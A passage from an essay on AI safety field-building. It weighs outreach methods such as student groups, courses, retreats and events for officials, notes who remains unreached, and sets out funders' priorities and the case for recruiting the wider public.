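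Outreach to officials and journalists is often better measured by whether it improves their work on AI than by whether it brings them into the field. An official whose minister has asked for an AI bill will work on AI whether or not anyone invites them to a workshop. Their p0 is close to 1, so the workshop is useful only if it improves the bill. Governments and newspapers now assign far more people to AI than they did in 2022, which creates more opportunities for outreach to improve their work. No organiser seems to have published evidence of how often it does.

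The table gives the likely changes since 2022 for the same kind of person. The p1 column leaves out growing competition for jobs, which lowers p1 for every kind of outreach.

| Kind of outreach | p0 | p1 | Value of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory talks and articles | Up (judgement) | Little change (judgement) | Little change (judgement) |
| Long-form video | Up (judgement) | Up slightly (judgement) | Little change (judgement) |
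| University groups | Up (judgement) | Up slightly (judgement) | Up (judgement) |
| Structured courses | Up (data) | Up slightly (judgement) | Up (judgement) |
| In-person retreats | Up (judgement) | Up (judgement) | Up (judgement) |
| One-to-one career advice | Up (judgement) | Up slightly (judgement) | Up (judgement) |
| Events for officials and journalists | Up (data) | Little change (judgement) | Up (judgement) |

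Even the two cells marked "data" rest on indirect evidence. The courses cell uses BlueDot's growth in 2023 before it paid for adverts, and the officials cell uses the number of staff in new government AI offices.

### Who still needs reaching

A new student group probably adds most at a university that has neither a group nor an informal circle already. When Gabriel Wu arrived at Harvard, it had no formal AI safety group, but seven to ten people met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk, and he joined them. At a university with no such circle, a worried student has fewer ways into the field, so p0 is likely to be lower. It may also be harder to find anyone to run a group there. None of the organisations that support groups has published entry rates for universities with and without them.

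At universities that already have a group, keeping it alive may be worth more than making it bigger. *Advice for AI safety university group organizers*, written after a January 2025 workshop, says that finding a successor is much easier than reviving a dead group. It adds that the most impactful careers to come out of groups have often been the organisers' own. Organisers are presumably the keenest students and so the most likely to have entered the field anyway, but running a group also gives them management practice. Kidd says he gained experience that way.

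*Advice* urges groups to concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a difference within two or three years. It recommends emailing them relevant papers, visiting professors during office hours, and holding small gatherings of well-informed people instead of large events. The author expects AI to take over safety research soon, so thinks anyone who needs five years of training will arrive too late. The recommendation is not based on undergraduates having already heard about AI risk.

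A commenter doubted that this favours graduate students, because people with little experience have often produced some of the best work in AI safety. The author found that encouraging, since undergraduates are easier to involve. Asya has seen some university students start doing useful work less than a year after first getting involved. Undergraduates can therefore be worth reaching even if time is short, and those who have already read about the risk have a head start.

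Mid-career professionals seem less well served. The former Googler could put a caller in New York in touch with a local organiser but didn't know where to send one in Boston, near the student groups at Harvard and MIT. Professionals also give up more if they change careers. A commenter on Asya's post had met dozens of people with experience in other good causes who felt pressured to work on AI regardless of their skills. Another commenter replied that Kairos has worded its decision emails to nudge some applicants towards other options, while trying not to discourage those who might read too much into a rejection. Talking someone out of a bad career change is also a kind of steering, but a count of entrants would not include it.

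There is very little evidence about people outside the main English-speaking centres. Films and online courses can reach them, but introductions depend on who lives nearby, and Kidd needed a flight from Australia. In 2025, 80,000 Hours planned to reach more Chinese students, but only those in English-speaking countries, who already have easier access to the field than students in China. Employers have trouble finding Mandarin speakers and Europeans who know about AI, so an extra recruit from these groups may be less likely to displace someone else than another Californian would be.

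### What funders want, and the case for ordinary people

In March 2026 Asya listed the projects that Asya or colleagues at Coefficient Giving would most like to see:

- articles and videos about AI risk, especially for new audiences
- retreats where promising university students meet professionals
- events that bring together thoughtful people who disagree about AI
- introductory workshops for policymakers, journalists and academics
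- larger conferences on AI risk that include newcomers
- programmes for mid-career professionals in the San Francisco Bay Area

Five of the six items on Asya's list bring people together, which news coverage is least able to replace. But she based the list partly on what had worked in the past, and most of that evidence comes from 2022 or earlier, so the list isn't a direct response to the change in public attention.

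Coefficient Giving also seeks people from outside computer science in its open call, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. The call's hypothetical examples include a retreat for law students, a conference for economists and a weekly meeting for professionals in London. This makes sense if p0 has risen unevenly. A machine learning student who starts worrying about AI probably knows someone who has taken a course on it, while an economist may not know that people in the field want economists to join them.

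Nearly everyone on these lists is a student, a professional or a person with influence. Transformer's essay calling for a movement of "normies" argues that the field has deliberately kept the public out and should now address ordinary people through their worries about work, children and surveillance. Akshyae Singh, co-founder of the Frame Fellowship, trains online creators to do this in an eight-week programme. He complains that people in the field rarely try anything without "absolute concrete proof" that it works. He may be exaggerating, since 80,000 Hours made three films without such proof.

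The essay also gives a reason to recruit more widely. It cites a 2025 report by the research group Seismic that found women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in the field, especially in technical jobs. If concern makes people more willing to join, recruiters' usual networks leave out many of the people whom news coverage has made most receptive. Nobody has tested whether inviting them would bring more people into the field than holding another event for computer science students.

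A wider audience also changes what counts as success. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, an 80,000 Hours article for people who can't switch careers, Wiblin (2026) says he thinks most of the public already wants AI developed more carefully but doesn't yet care enough to frighten politicians. He also thinks the public's combined influence could exceed that of the AI companies. If he is right, a film could do a great deal of good even if no viewer entered the field. Its makers would then have to show that voters cared more about AI afterwards, because a count of new researchers would miss that effect. A count of views can't show whether viewers cared more or entered the field.
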